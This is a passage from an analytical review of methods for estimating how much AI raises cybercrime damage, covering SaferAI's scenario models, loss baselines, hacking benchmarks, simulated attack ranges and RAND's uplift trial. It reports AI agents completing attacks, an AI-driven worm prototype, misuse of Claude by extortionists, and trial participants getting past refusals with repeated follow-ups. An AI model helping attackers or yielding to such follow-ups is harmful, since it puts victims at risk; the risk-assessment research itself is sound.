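- A ten-person group has enough working time for about 150 attempts a year.
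- The number of known successes suggests 350 attempts, if one in ten succeeds.
- A group that needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated would have to make 400.

They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the first calculation. The low ends of both ranges imply 75 attempts a year by all these groups together, and the high ends imply 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them shows how uncertain these estimates are, even for a common crime.

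Missing data on failed attacks can distort the estimate of uplift even when the estimate of baseline damage is right. Suppose investigators know that a group succeeds 35 times a year. It might make 350 attempts with a 10 percent success rate, or 700 with a 5 percent success rate, and the damage would be the same. But if AI raised the success rate to 20 percent, the damage would double in the first case and quadruple in the second.

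One specialist reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the reviewer's suggested changes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished set of numbers may stay too close to them. Having several specialists build separate models and then reconcile them would avoid this but cost more.

### What "without AI" means now

SaferAI's baseline assumes that attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test problems in the study. Most of its data comes from the two or three years before the 2025 report, when, the team argues, few attackers made much use of AI. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the Cybench problems. Defining the baseline by what AI can do, rather than by year, keeps the definition the same as models improve. But the data gets older, and Murray and colleagues warn that figures more than a year old may already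 be wrong.

Lukosiute and colleagues present GovAI's $500 billion figure as the scale of cybercrime today. It combines a survey from 2020 with spending figures from 2024 and a business survey published in 2025. Anterola and colleagues reuse it as a "no-AI" baseline, but it is not quite that, because only the 2020 survey predates ChatGPT. If AI already accounted for $25 billion of the $500 billion and then raised the total to $600 billion, its marginal risk would be $125 billion, not $100 billion.

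More recent data would make this problem worse. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) summarises an Anthropic report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included state-linked spies, criminals who stole data in bulk and a lone political hacker. Anthropic concluded that the main difference between such attackers is "no longer sophistication but intent". A survey of victims in late 2026 would therefore measure crime committed with AI.

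Estimates of the damage AI causes depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose cybercrime cost $400 billion in 2022 and $600 billion in 2026, and would have cost $500 billion in 2026 if AI had not existed. An analyst who uses 2022 as the baseline attributes $200 billion to AI, although half of that has other causes, such as economic growth. An analyst who uses 2026 as the baseline counts only the damage that later models add, because the baseline already includes the $100 billion added by AI. A correct estimate requires the $500 billion figure, which nobody can observe.

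Analysts also have to decide whether defenders in this imaginary 2026 have AI. If they don't, the comparison gives AI's net effect on crime, which Lukosiute and colleagues think could be beneficial. If they do, it isolates what attackers gain from AI. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a company that mixes them up could count its model's defensive benefits twice.

### Data that would narrow the range

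Better victim surveys would probably help most. If the British survey covered the cost of all incidents in a year, GovAI would no longer have to guess at the multiplier of three. Including more large employers would make the average more stable, and asking about more types of crime would settle the dispute between 14 and 30 percent. Lukosiute and colleagues would also like several countries to run the same survey more often, so that researchers rely less on GDP to extrapolate to the rest of the world.

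Insurers learn about losses sooner, and they check the losses victims report. But their customers are not typical. In a 2025 survey that Sano cites, only 8.8 percent of owners of small and medium-sized Japanese businesses said they had cyber insurance. The number of claims is also hard to interpret without the number of policies. US insurers received more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before, while the frequency of claims at Coalition barely changed. Both could be true if insurers sold more policies. Premiums are a worse guide than claims, since Rosanes reports that average premiums fell by about 11 percent in 2025 even as incidents became more frequent.

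Few insurers can separate out the part AI played in their claims. Its role is usually unclear, though some cases are obvious, as when one of Coalition's customers lost $190,000 after an employee took a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims involving AI, and that many of these claims are recorded under other labels. Insurers could start by recording the type of crime and any sign of AI on every claim, and by publishing the number of policies alongside the number of claims.

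Incident reports are quicker still, but they depend on someone having time to investigate. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes security companies with no capacity for new clients. Once that happens, the number of cases they handle stops rising even if attacks keep increasing.

Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that any yearly total will reveal AI's effect. They would choose a representative set of crimes, weight each by the damage it does, and watch for signs of AI use in each, such as AI-written code in malicious software or talk of AI tools on criminal forums. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether damage from a given crime had risen by, say, 20 percent. Some of these signs are ambiguous. For example, AI might replace workers in scam compounds, or it might make each worker more profitable, so that the gangs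 want more of them. The panel would still be estimating, but it would consider one crime at a time and have more evidence than SaferAI's team had.

AI companies hold some of the missing information on failed attacks. According to Rosanes, Anthropic found that the political hacker had broken into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Victims and insurers would rarely know about the other 28. If AI companies published such counts regularly, modellers could estimate success rates for attackers who use AI. The rate for attackers without AI would still have to come from older records or uplift studies.

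## Which scenarios are modelled and how much of the risk they cover

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much the model would add to the total damage attackers do, but analysts can only estimate damage for attacks they have described in some detail. If they ask experts about "ransomware", one may picture an attack on a dental practice and another an attack on a national hospital chain, and the average of their answers fits neither. Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that they gave up some breadth because each scenario needed a lot of detail before anyone could estimate it credibly.

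Detailed scenarios also take a long time to model. A single SaferAI scenario can take a panel of experts a month of part-time work. At that rate, the 560 combinations in the paper's example would take one panel almost 47 years. Simulated experts are faster, but somebody still has to describe every scenario and estimate its baseline. Researchers therefore model a few scenarios, and how much we can infer from these about the total risk depends on how the researchers chose them.

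### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI describes an attack by who carries it out, whom they attack and how. Other features mostly follow from these three. For example, the target largely determines how good the defences are, and the attacker and method together suggest the motive. SaferAI took each list from an existing source so that others could repeat the exercise. The attackers are RAND's five levels, the targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the methods are the seven kinds of attack in DeepMind's basket. Multiplying the five levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven kinds of attack gives the figure of 560.

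For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues changed two of the lists. They grouped the sectors into four types of target: organisations with money or valuable data, targets of interest to spies, critical infrastructure, and transport and emergency services. They also revised the list of attack types, because some of DeepMind's categories cover only part of an attack. Phishing, for instance, does little damage until the attacker uses the access it provides.

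The team then cut the list to nine scenarios over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that have been common, such as ransomware against companies, and removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably.

| | Attacker | Target | General type of attack |
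|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small and medium companies, regional banks | Email fraud that redirects payments |
| 2 | OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Data theft and extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium companies | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Denial of service, sometimes with a ransom demand |
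| 5 | OC3 | Companies with 75 to 250 employees | Ransomware |
| 6 | OC3 | Companies with hundreds to a few thousand employees | Ransomware |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| 8 | OC4 | Large electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| 9 | OC5 | Large defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

When selecting scenarios, the team left out attacks where they expected little help from AI, so their finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios is not evidence that AI raises the risk of most cybercrime.

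The realism rule is a bigger problem. Hobbyists can't attack a power station today because they lack the skill, but AI might give it to them. GovAI's worm study assumes a similar change, in which many lone professionals gain an ability that almost none of them have now. A strict realism rule would have excluded that scenario at the start.

The table also leaves out transport and emergency services, and both infrastructure scenarios are about electricity. All nine targets are organisations, although individuals bear about $200 billion of the $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate. SaferAI measures only economic damage, although it acknowledges that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

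### Do attackers move up to larger targets?

Murray and colleagues built two pairs of scenarios to look for target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. In the ransomware pair, a criminal group of about ten people attacks either a small company, for an average ransom of around $100,000, or a large one, for around $1 million. In the electricity pair, a state-sponsored group attacks either a company with about 500,000 customers or one with 7 to 9 million. For each scenario, they compared the number of attackers and of successful attacks a year at three levels of AI: none, the best available in 2025, and a future system able to solve every problem in the tests they used.

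If AI helped ransomware groups move up to larger targets, more of them should attack large companies. The models showed little increase in the number of groups doing so. The number attacking small companies did grow, and successful attacks on small companies rose much more than those on large ones. Murray and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware.

In the electricity results, the number of attackers targeting large companies rose relative to the number targeting small ones, mostly between the 2025 level and the future system. This could be target uplift, but successful attacks on large companies rose less than those on small ones.

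None of this is strong evidence about real attackers. Simulated experts supplied the AI estimates for the large-company ransomware scenario and for both electricity scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, their estimates implied that AI at the 2025 level would reduce expected damage to large companies. Their stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled criminals or get in their way, but a flaw in the method also contributed. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper end lowers the average. An error like this in one scenario of a pair can hide target uplift or make it appear where there is none.

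The design also counts attackers without tracking whether they change targets, a problem that better estimates wouldn't solve. Suppose ten groups attack small companies and two attack large ones. With AI, three groups move from small companies to large ones and five newcomers start on small companies, so the counts become 12 and five. The counts would be the same if no group had moved and AI had attracted two newcomers to small companies and three to large ones. Only the first case is target uplift, and distinguishing the two cases would require a model of how a group chooses its victims.

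SaferAI's usual method also doesn't work when an attack has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so an expert can't say that AI would double or triple it. The expert has to estimate an absolute number instead, with no past cases to start from.

### Searching by system, by dimension or by severity

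Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to search for hazards more systematically in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, starting from the AI system instead of the attack. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question".

The taxonomy divides the characteristics of a system and its surroundings into four categories: capabilities (such as planning), domain knowledge (such as knowledge of software flaws), affordances (things the system can use or reach, such as the internet), and impact domains (parts of society or nature that could be harmed). Each category branches through further levels, five in all, down to individual hazards.

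An assessor imagines one aspect at a time at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and works out which harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this step "bottleneck analysis", though GovAI uses "bottleneck" to mean an ability that attackers lack. The assessor can then look at combinations of aspects. For example, knowledge of software flaws might be fairly harmless in a system that can't reach a network, but dangerous in one with privileged access.

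This should turn up hazards that SaferAI's list of past attacks would miss, including harm from an AI system that fails at its task without anyone misusing it. But the lowest levels of the taxonomy contain only examples, and assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing. They have no fixed rule for when to stop looking, although they must write down why they stopped. The taxonomy makes gaps easier to notice but can't prove that there are none. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

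Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks by seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both are behind it.
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting.
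- **Linearity:** whether it follows a simple chain of causes or involves feedback.
- **Reach:** whether it falls on those directly involved or on outsiders.
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

These allow 192 combinations. Chin applies them to six risks that people already discuss, including cyberattacks, environmental damage and loss of control over AI, and doesn't search through the combinations. The main benefit is that a safeguard for one risk may suit others with the same features. Checking customers' identities, for example, could help against any kind of intentional misuse.

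The seven dimensions are too coarse for choosing among cyber scenarios such as ransomware and email fraud. Even cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks differ on only one of them. Chin assigns the latter to humans, whereas AI agents could in theory carry out a cyberattack alone.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Chin labels the harm from cyberattacks as falling mainly on those directly involved, but in the NotPetya study that GovAI relies on, customers of the infected companies bore most of the losses. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the paper maps only one pathway for each risk, without probabilities.

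GovAI's researchers chose scenarios largely by severity, which led them to destructive worms and a $100 billion blackout. SaferAI preferred common attacks. Destructive worms are rare, and none of its nine scenarios involves one. Both groups modelled power outages, but SaferAI's larger outage scenario leaves about a million customers without power, while GovAI's affects around 100 million people.

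Which scenarios are better to model depends on the decision they will inform. Common crimes probably cause most of the damage in an ordinary year, so SaferAI's focus on them suits a limit on yearly losses. But most company thresholds, like California's law, concern single disasters, and a list of common crimes is poorly suited to assessing those.

### New kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues accept that their method favours familiar attacks. Experts suggested to them that AI could lead to new attackers (such as an AI agent acting by itself), new targets (such as self-driving vehicles) and new methods (such as AI-driven worms). The methodology paper says modellers should look for attacks that only AI makes possible, but the cyber report's rules for choosing scenarios don't include novelty.

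They reply that the models cover only the next 12 months, during which new scenarios are likely to be "a fairly small part of the risk universe". They give no data to support this judgement. The paper came out in December 2025, so the 12 months are nearly over.

One of the three novelties now exists in a laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that uses AI to reason as it spreads through a network of different kinds of machine. An expert quoted by Scientific American said this worm can learn, whereas older ones could only follow their designer's instructions. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment, so it has caused no losses. The prototype shows that SaferAI's experts named a realistic possibility, but not that criminals are using such worms.

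Known misuse fits SaferAI's reply better. The people in Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 were spies, data thieves and a political hacker, all familiar kinds of attacker with familiar aims. But the report covers only one company's models, and it predates the autumn rise in incidents recorded by Marsh, the insurance broker. Marsh's count also doesn't separate new kinds of attack from old ones. For now, the reply looks right about the number of incidents, though there is some doubt about the last few months.

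It could still be wrong about the damage. If new kinds of attack made up only 2 percent of incidents but each cost 50 times as much as an ordinary one, they would cause about half of all losses.

AI can also increase the number of attacks one person can carry out, even when the type of attack is familiar. In 2025, a criminal used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. On SaferAI's list, this is ordinary data theft and extortion. But RAND's levels are based on an operation's people, time and money, and one person with a capable agent may do the work of a team. In that case, the list would still include the scenario, but the estimate of how many attacks one person can attempt would be far too low.

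### Chains of criminals and rare disasters

In scenario 3, criminals steal login details and sell them. The theft itself does little damage beyond the cost of cleaning infected computers. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the details in another attack. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft carefully but estimated the buyers' attacks roughly, and considered only ransomware.

Buyers have other uses for stolen logins. In Scenario 2, an attacker starts by buying access to an organisation in order to steal its data. If AI increased the supply of stolen logins by 50 percent and made buyers 50 percent more likely to succeed with each one, the damage could rise by 125 percent. An analysis of suppliers or buyers alone would show only a 50 percent increase. Murray and colleagues suggest using the output of one model as the input of the next, but they haven't done this yet.

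Rare, extreme losses also make the average loss hard for experts to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks in a thousand cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, although almost every victim loses $1 million. An expert has to think of the $10 billion attack and judge how rare it is, which is hard to do by intuition.

SaferAI's calculations can't correct an expert who forgets. For quantities such as damage, the team fits each expert's answers to a PERT distribution, a curve with a fixed minimum and maximum. Its average is

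(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

With a minimum of $100,000, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $10 million, the average is $2.35 million. The simulation will never draw a value above $10 million, however many times it runs.

The spread in SaferAI's results shows how unsure the experts are about *average* yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Being 90 percent confident that average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion is different from expecting damage above $1 billion in nine years out of ten. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risk where extreme losses matter, and recommend modelling these losses separately. They also say decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount, which is closer to how companies define catastrophe.

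### Why the nine results don't give a total

The scenarios are too narrow for the sum of their nine results to be compared with a limit on total risk. Scenario 5 covers companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million and scenario 6 those with $250 million to $1 billion, so a company with revenue of $100 million belongs to neither. Other scenarios could overlap. If the team counted everything buyers do with stolen logins in scenario 3, it would count some of scenario 2's losses twice.

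Errors in the scenario estimates might not cancel when the estimates are summed. The same language model simulated all the experts, and in the one scenario that human experts also estimated, it gave a lower total risk than they did. If its estimates are too low in every scenario, adding more scenarios won't make the errors cancel.

Wisakanto and colleagues don't add risks together, warning that a single figure for a whole system hides the differences between kinds of risk. Their report card gives the highest risk level in each part of the taxonomy and the highest overall, so that many mild scenarios can't hide a severe one. It also sorts scenarios by the kind of damage they do to society, such as infrastructure failure or economic collapse. Taking the maximum avoids double counting, but it ignores how damage adds up across scenarios. An AI system that added $10 billion of damage a year through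 one kind of attack would look worse than one that added $1 billion a year through each of 30 kinds, although the second would do three times as much damage.

Murray and colleagues propose treating each scenario as a sample from a broader category. An analyst would work out how the scenario relates to its category, then translate a limit on total risk into a limit for that scenario. In its simplest form, the calculation is

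added risk in the category = added risk in the scenario ÷ the scenario's share of the category

Suppose AI adds $20 million a year to the damage from scenario 5. If that scenario accounts for 5 percent of all ransomware damage, AI adds $400 million a year to the total, or $1 billion if the share is 2 percent. Better data on losses could help determine the share.

The formula also assumes that AI helps attackers equally throughout the category, which is harder to check. SaferAI's own results give reason to doubt this, because at the 2025 level of AI its models show ransomware damage rising for small companies and falling for large ones. The fall may be an error, but an analyst who modelled only small companies and scaled up the result would not have seen it.

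## Whether test scores show how much an attacker gains

For each of its nine scenarios, SaferAI estimated how much a given AI model would help the attacker, based on the model's scores on two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Its damage estimates therefore depend on whether those scores are a good guide to what a criminal could do with the model.

### The two tests

Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must get past the security of a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles cover areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. Each is listed with the fastest human team's solve time in the original competition, as a rough measure of difficulty.

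*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which the software's owners had paid "bug bounties", rewards of $10 to $30,485 for reporting a flaw. Each flaw is used in three tasks. In Detect, the AI has to find a flaw and write an attack that works on the current software but fails on a repaired version. In Exploit, it is given a description of the flaw and has to write the attack. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

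Murray and colleagues considered 24 tests for their cyber report. They wanted tests that no AI had yet mastered, that other researchers trusted, and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most candidates failed because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. The team used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Neither test covers deceiving people, although the first of SaferAI's scenarios is email fraud. For steps that involve deception, the team assumed that a model's technical scores still partly indicate how much it would help an attacker.

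### From a score to an imaginary AI

SaferAI took the best scores as of October 2025 to be 55 percent on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5 percent on BountyBench's Detect task, by OpenAI's Codex agent running o3. But the experts had made their estimates for an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had to convert each score into a "hardest task solved".

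BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank its tasks in four different ways and combined the results into a list of 47. Codex had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The team then added up ranks from the easiest task until the next one would have taken the total past 113:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

Murray and colleagues therefore treated Codex as an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. Such an AI would solve about 30 percent of the list, whereas Codex solved 12.5 percent, and only two of the 14 tasks are among the five that Codex solved. They call the procedure imperfect. They also note that Codex had three tries at each task, which slightly overstates its ability, and that the public rankings lacked results for newer models, which probably makes their estimate of the state of the art too low.

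The Cybench conversion has a similar problem. After counting untested puzzles as failures, the researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the level of a puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 45 minutes. The next puzzle below that level took 43 minutes in the set the simulated experts considered, but only 11 minutes in the set of five given to the human experts. The same score could therefore represent quite different levels of ability, depending on which experts were estimating.

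The choice of Detect also matters, because Codex scored 12.5 percent on it while the best agent on Exploit at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 67.5 percent. Murray and colleagues chose Detect because it was the hardest task and the most relevant to their scenarios. That makes sense for an attacker who needs a flaw nobody knows about. But many criminals use published flaws against companies that haven't installed the fix, and for them the Exploit score is probably the better guide.

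### What happens when AI solves everything

Anthropic has since run Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench puzzles, and the model succeeded every time. In April 2026 the company called the test "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

Progress on BountyBench is harder to judge. *Antiproof* (2026), which introduces a system for finding software flaws, gives 20 percent as the highest previously published detection rate. In its own comparison, general coding agents found 27 to 31 of 46 known flaws, and the specialised system found 44. These results don't show that AI has mastered the original Detect task, which requires a working attack, because here the AI only had to report the right flaw. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. On a second set of 20 flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026, the general agents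 found 8 to 12. Claude Code's detection rate fell from 67 percent on the first set to 40 percent on the second, while one version of Codex did about equally well on both.

Researchers call a test "saturated" when AI solves nearly all of it. Saturation is the highest of the three AI capability levels in SaferAI's risk models, so the models can't distinguish between systems beyond it. An AI that barely solves the last puzzle gets the same estimate as one that could attack a well-defended bank. Today, Cybench would also fail SaferAI's first requirement, that no AI had mastered the test.

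Saturation also makes the risk models rely on their least certain estimates. The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers or the amount of damage as the tasks got harder, because they were imagining an AI that nobody had seen. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers *less*. But experts who were guessing in 2025 about an AI that could solve all of Cybench can now look at one, and they could revise those estimates without replacing the test.

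Replacing the test would be more work, since each estimate refers to particular tasks. One of several possible replacements is *ExploitBench* (2026), which grades how far an AI gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. All nine models tested could reach the faulty code for at least 38 of the flaws. Mythos Preview also reached the hardest level for 18, while the publicly available models couldn't reliably get past V8's main internal barrier. Anthropic prefers CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent on it, up from 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, so CyberGym may not stay useful for long either.

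Running many trials doesn't guarantee a robust score. Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser and ran five trials on each, for 250 in total. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, apparently because it stopped wasting effort on flaws it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit.

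### Simulated networks

Real attackers have to combine many skills over hours or weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI has to complete a whole attack. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

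Progress since then has been fast. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that UK AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available while Mythos was not. Mythos Preview failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a newer version of Mythos has completed all of UK AISI's simulations. UK AISI also estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time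 to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

A range resembles a real attack more closely than a puzzle does, so it should be a better indicator for a risk model. But UK AISI found that the score depends on how much computing the AI uses. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing by the same factor, performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. SaferAI gives every attacker an AI with the same ability. If UK AISI's finding holds outside the test, a state-sponsored group with $10 million could get much more out of the same model than a hobbyist with $1,000, and a single score would not show the difference.

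The ranges also lack some of the obstacles real attackers face. Anthropic concludes from outside tests that Mythos Preview could attack at least small company networks with weak security, but notes that nobody was defending the simulated networks.

### The criticism that tests miss real-world risk

Even a perfect measure of an AI's skill wouldn't show whether criminals would use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a test score covers only the hazard and part of how often attackers would exploit it. Attackers are likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims at once, is easy to use and doesn't make them easier to detect. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

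Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing that year. A separate count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly in March 2023, when a service that gave away web addresses closed. They suggest that writing the emails had never limited the criminals. Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

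Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might plausibly ask a chatbot, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90 percent of the questions and got between 33 and 55 percent right. The same models complied with only 8 to 34 percent of an older set of openly criminal requests. A company that tested its safeguards only with the older set would greatly overestimate how well they work.

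Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, though these scores alone might seem alarming. They think chatbots helped attackers work somewhat faster with familiar techniques, but did not let them attack many more victims or enable complete beginners to carry out an attack. This rating is a judgement, and another analyst could weigh the same factors and rate the risk as high. Their evidence that criminals made little use of AI also comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, well before the increase in incidents that insurers and brokers reported in autumn 2026. Their main argument still holds, because an analyst has to find out what criminals do with a capability however much they use it.

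SaferAI accepts most of the criticism. Murray and colleagues cite the paper in arguing that companies shouldn't stop at capability scores, and Swanda co-wrote their cyber report. They add the missing factors to the risk model and keep the test as an indicator. They would prefer to use uplift studies, but these are expensive and can only cover AI that already exists. A benchmark is cheaper to run, and anyone can repeat it on a new model and get a comparable number. Experts can also estimate the effect of an AI that solves tasks no current model can, so the risk model can cover future AI.

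This is a good defence of using tests, but it doesn't show that the two tests SaferAI chose predict uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connects a benchmark score to any factor in their risk models. Instead, real or simulated experts used their judgement to turn scores into probabilities.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the argument that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Both points seem right. A company can reasonably investigate further when a score jumps, even if it can't convert the jump into dollars.

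### RAND's randomised trial

The best direct evidence on cyber uplift comes from a randomised controlled trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. The researchers studied how much AI helps people less skilled than expert hackers, and compared novices with more technical participants.

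Only half the participants could use AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work through three simulated attacks of increasing difficulty, which involved operating in networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
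|---|---|---|
| Share who completed the easiest attack | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The uplift estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, so differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. The differences in speed weren't significant either. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

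The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that AI didn't help. In a hypothetical trial, 12 of 40 novices with AI completed an attack, compared with 5 of 40 without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 35. This result is compatible with AI making no difference or with AI tripling the success rate.

Risk models also need a different measure from the increase in percentage points. SaferAI's efficacy uplift is a ratio, and the ratio for an 18-point increase depends on what share of novices succeed without AI. A rise from 2 to 20 percent is tenfold, while a rise from 60 to 78 percent is an increase of less than a third.

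A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can rule out very large effects on ordinary participants, but not a tenfold increase in rare successes on the harder attacks. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing one of these attacks from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The researchers would most likely see no more than one success in either group. But GovAI estimates that there are at least 10,000 lone professional hackers, and among 10,000 people the same change would raise the number able to carry out the attack from 10 to 100.

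Two other tentative findings are useful for risk models. For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. In SaferAI's equation, this would affect the number of actors more than the chance that an experienced attacker succeeds. The increase in speed, if real, would mainly affect the number of attempts. But the speed figures cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slower people finish, the true gain in speed would be larger than the measured one.

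Safeguards also slowed some participants in RAND's trial. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of that half, or about one in five participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. SaferAI assumes that attackers have complete access to a model's abilities, so its risk models and RAND's trial measure different things even when they concern AI from the same year.

### The same challenges in April 2026

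RAND's results were out of date by the time it published them in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report that Claude Code, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They ran it with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

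Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete challenges that nearly all the trial's participants failed. This is strong evidence of the agent's ability, but it isn't a second uplift trial, because the people running the agent were researchers who already knew that the challenges could be solved. A novice might choose the wrong target, give up during installation or fail to notice that the agent had stopped. The result also shows that the way people use AI can make a large difference. The trial's participants used chatbots and had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves, whereas the agent carried out most of the steps itself.

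In one case, an AI model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that attackers could likewise exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Leftover progress also distorts test scores, because it makes the model that uses it look more capable than it is.

There is little other evidence from human participants. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a study in which one novice used an AI hacking tool on five challenges from the previous year's competition, and compares the novice with 29 people who had taken part in that competition. This is a good way to observe how a beginner learns to use the tool, but one person's results can't show how much it would help beginners in general.

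### What a trial cannot cover

A trial takes months and can measure only AI that already exists, so its results go out of date quickly, as RAND's did. Faster trials would help, but a company deciding whether to train a more powerful model needs an estimate for an AI that nobody can test yet.

The choice of participants also limits what a trial can show. RAND's results apply to novices and people with some technical skill. They don't show how much AI would help a ransomware gang, whose members already know how to break into networks and might mainly want to attack more of them. Volunteers in a legal exercise have different motives from criminals and face no risk of arrest.

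A realistic trial is practically impossible for attackers at the top of RAND's scale. Murray and colleagues give the example of spying by a leading state, which no researcher could reproduce with and without AI. Even if an intelligence agency ran such a comparison on its own staff, it would have little reason to publish the result. Modellers will have to keep relying on expert judgement, tests of single skills and what investigators learn from real operations for these attackers.

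### Trials that would test the link

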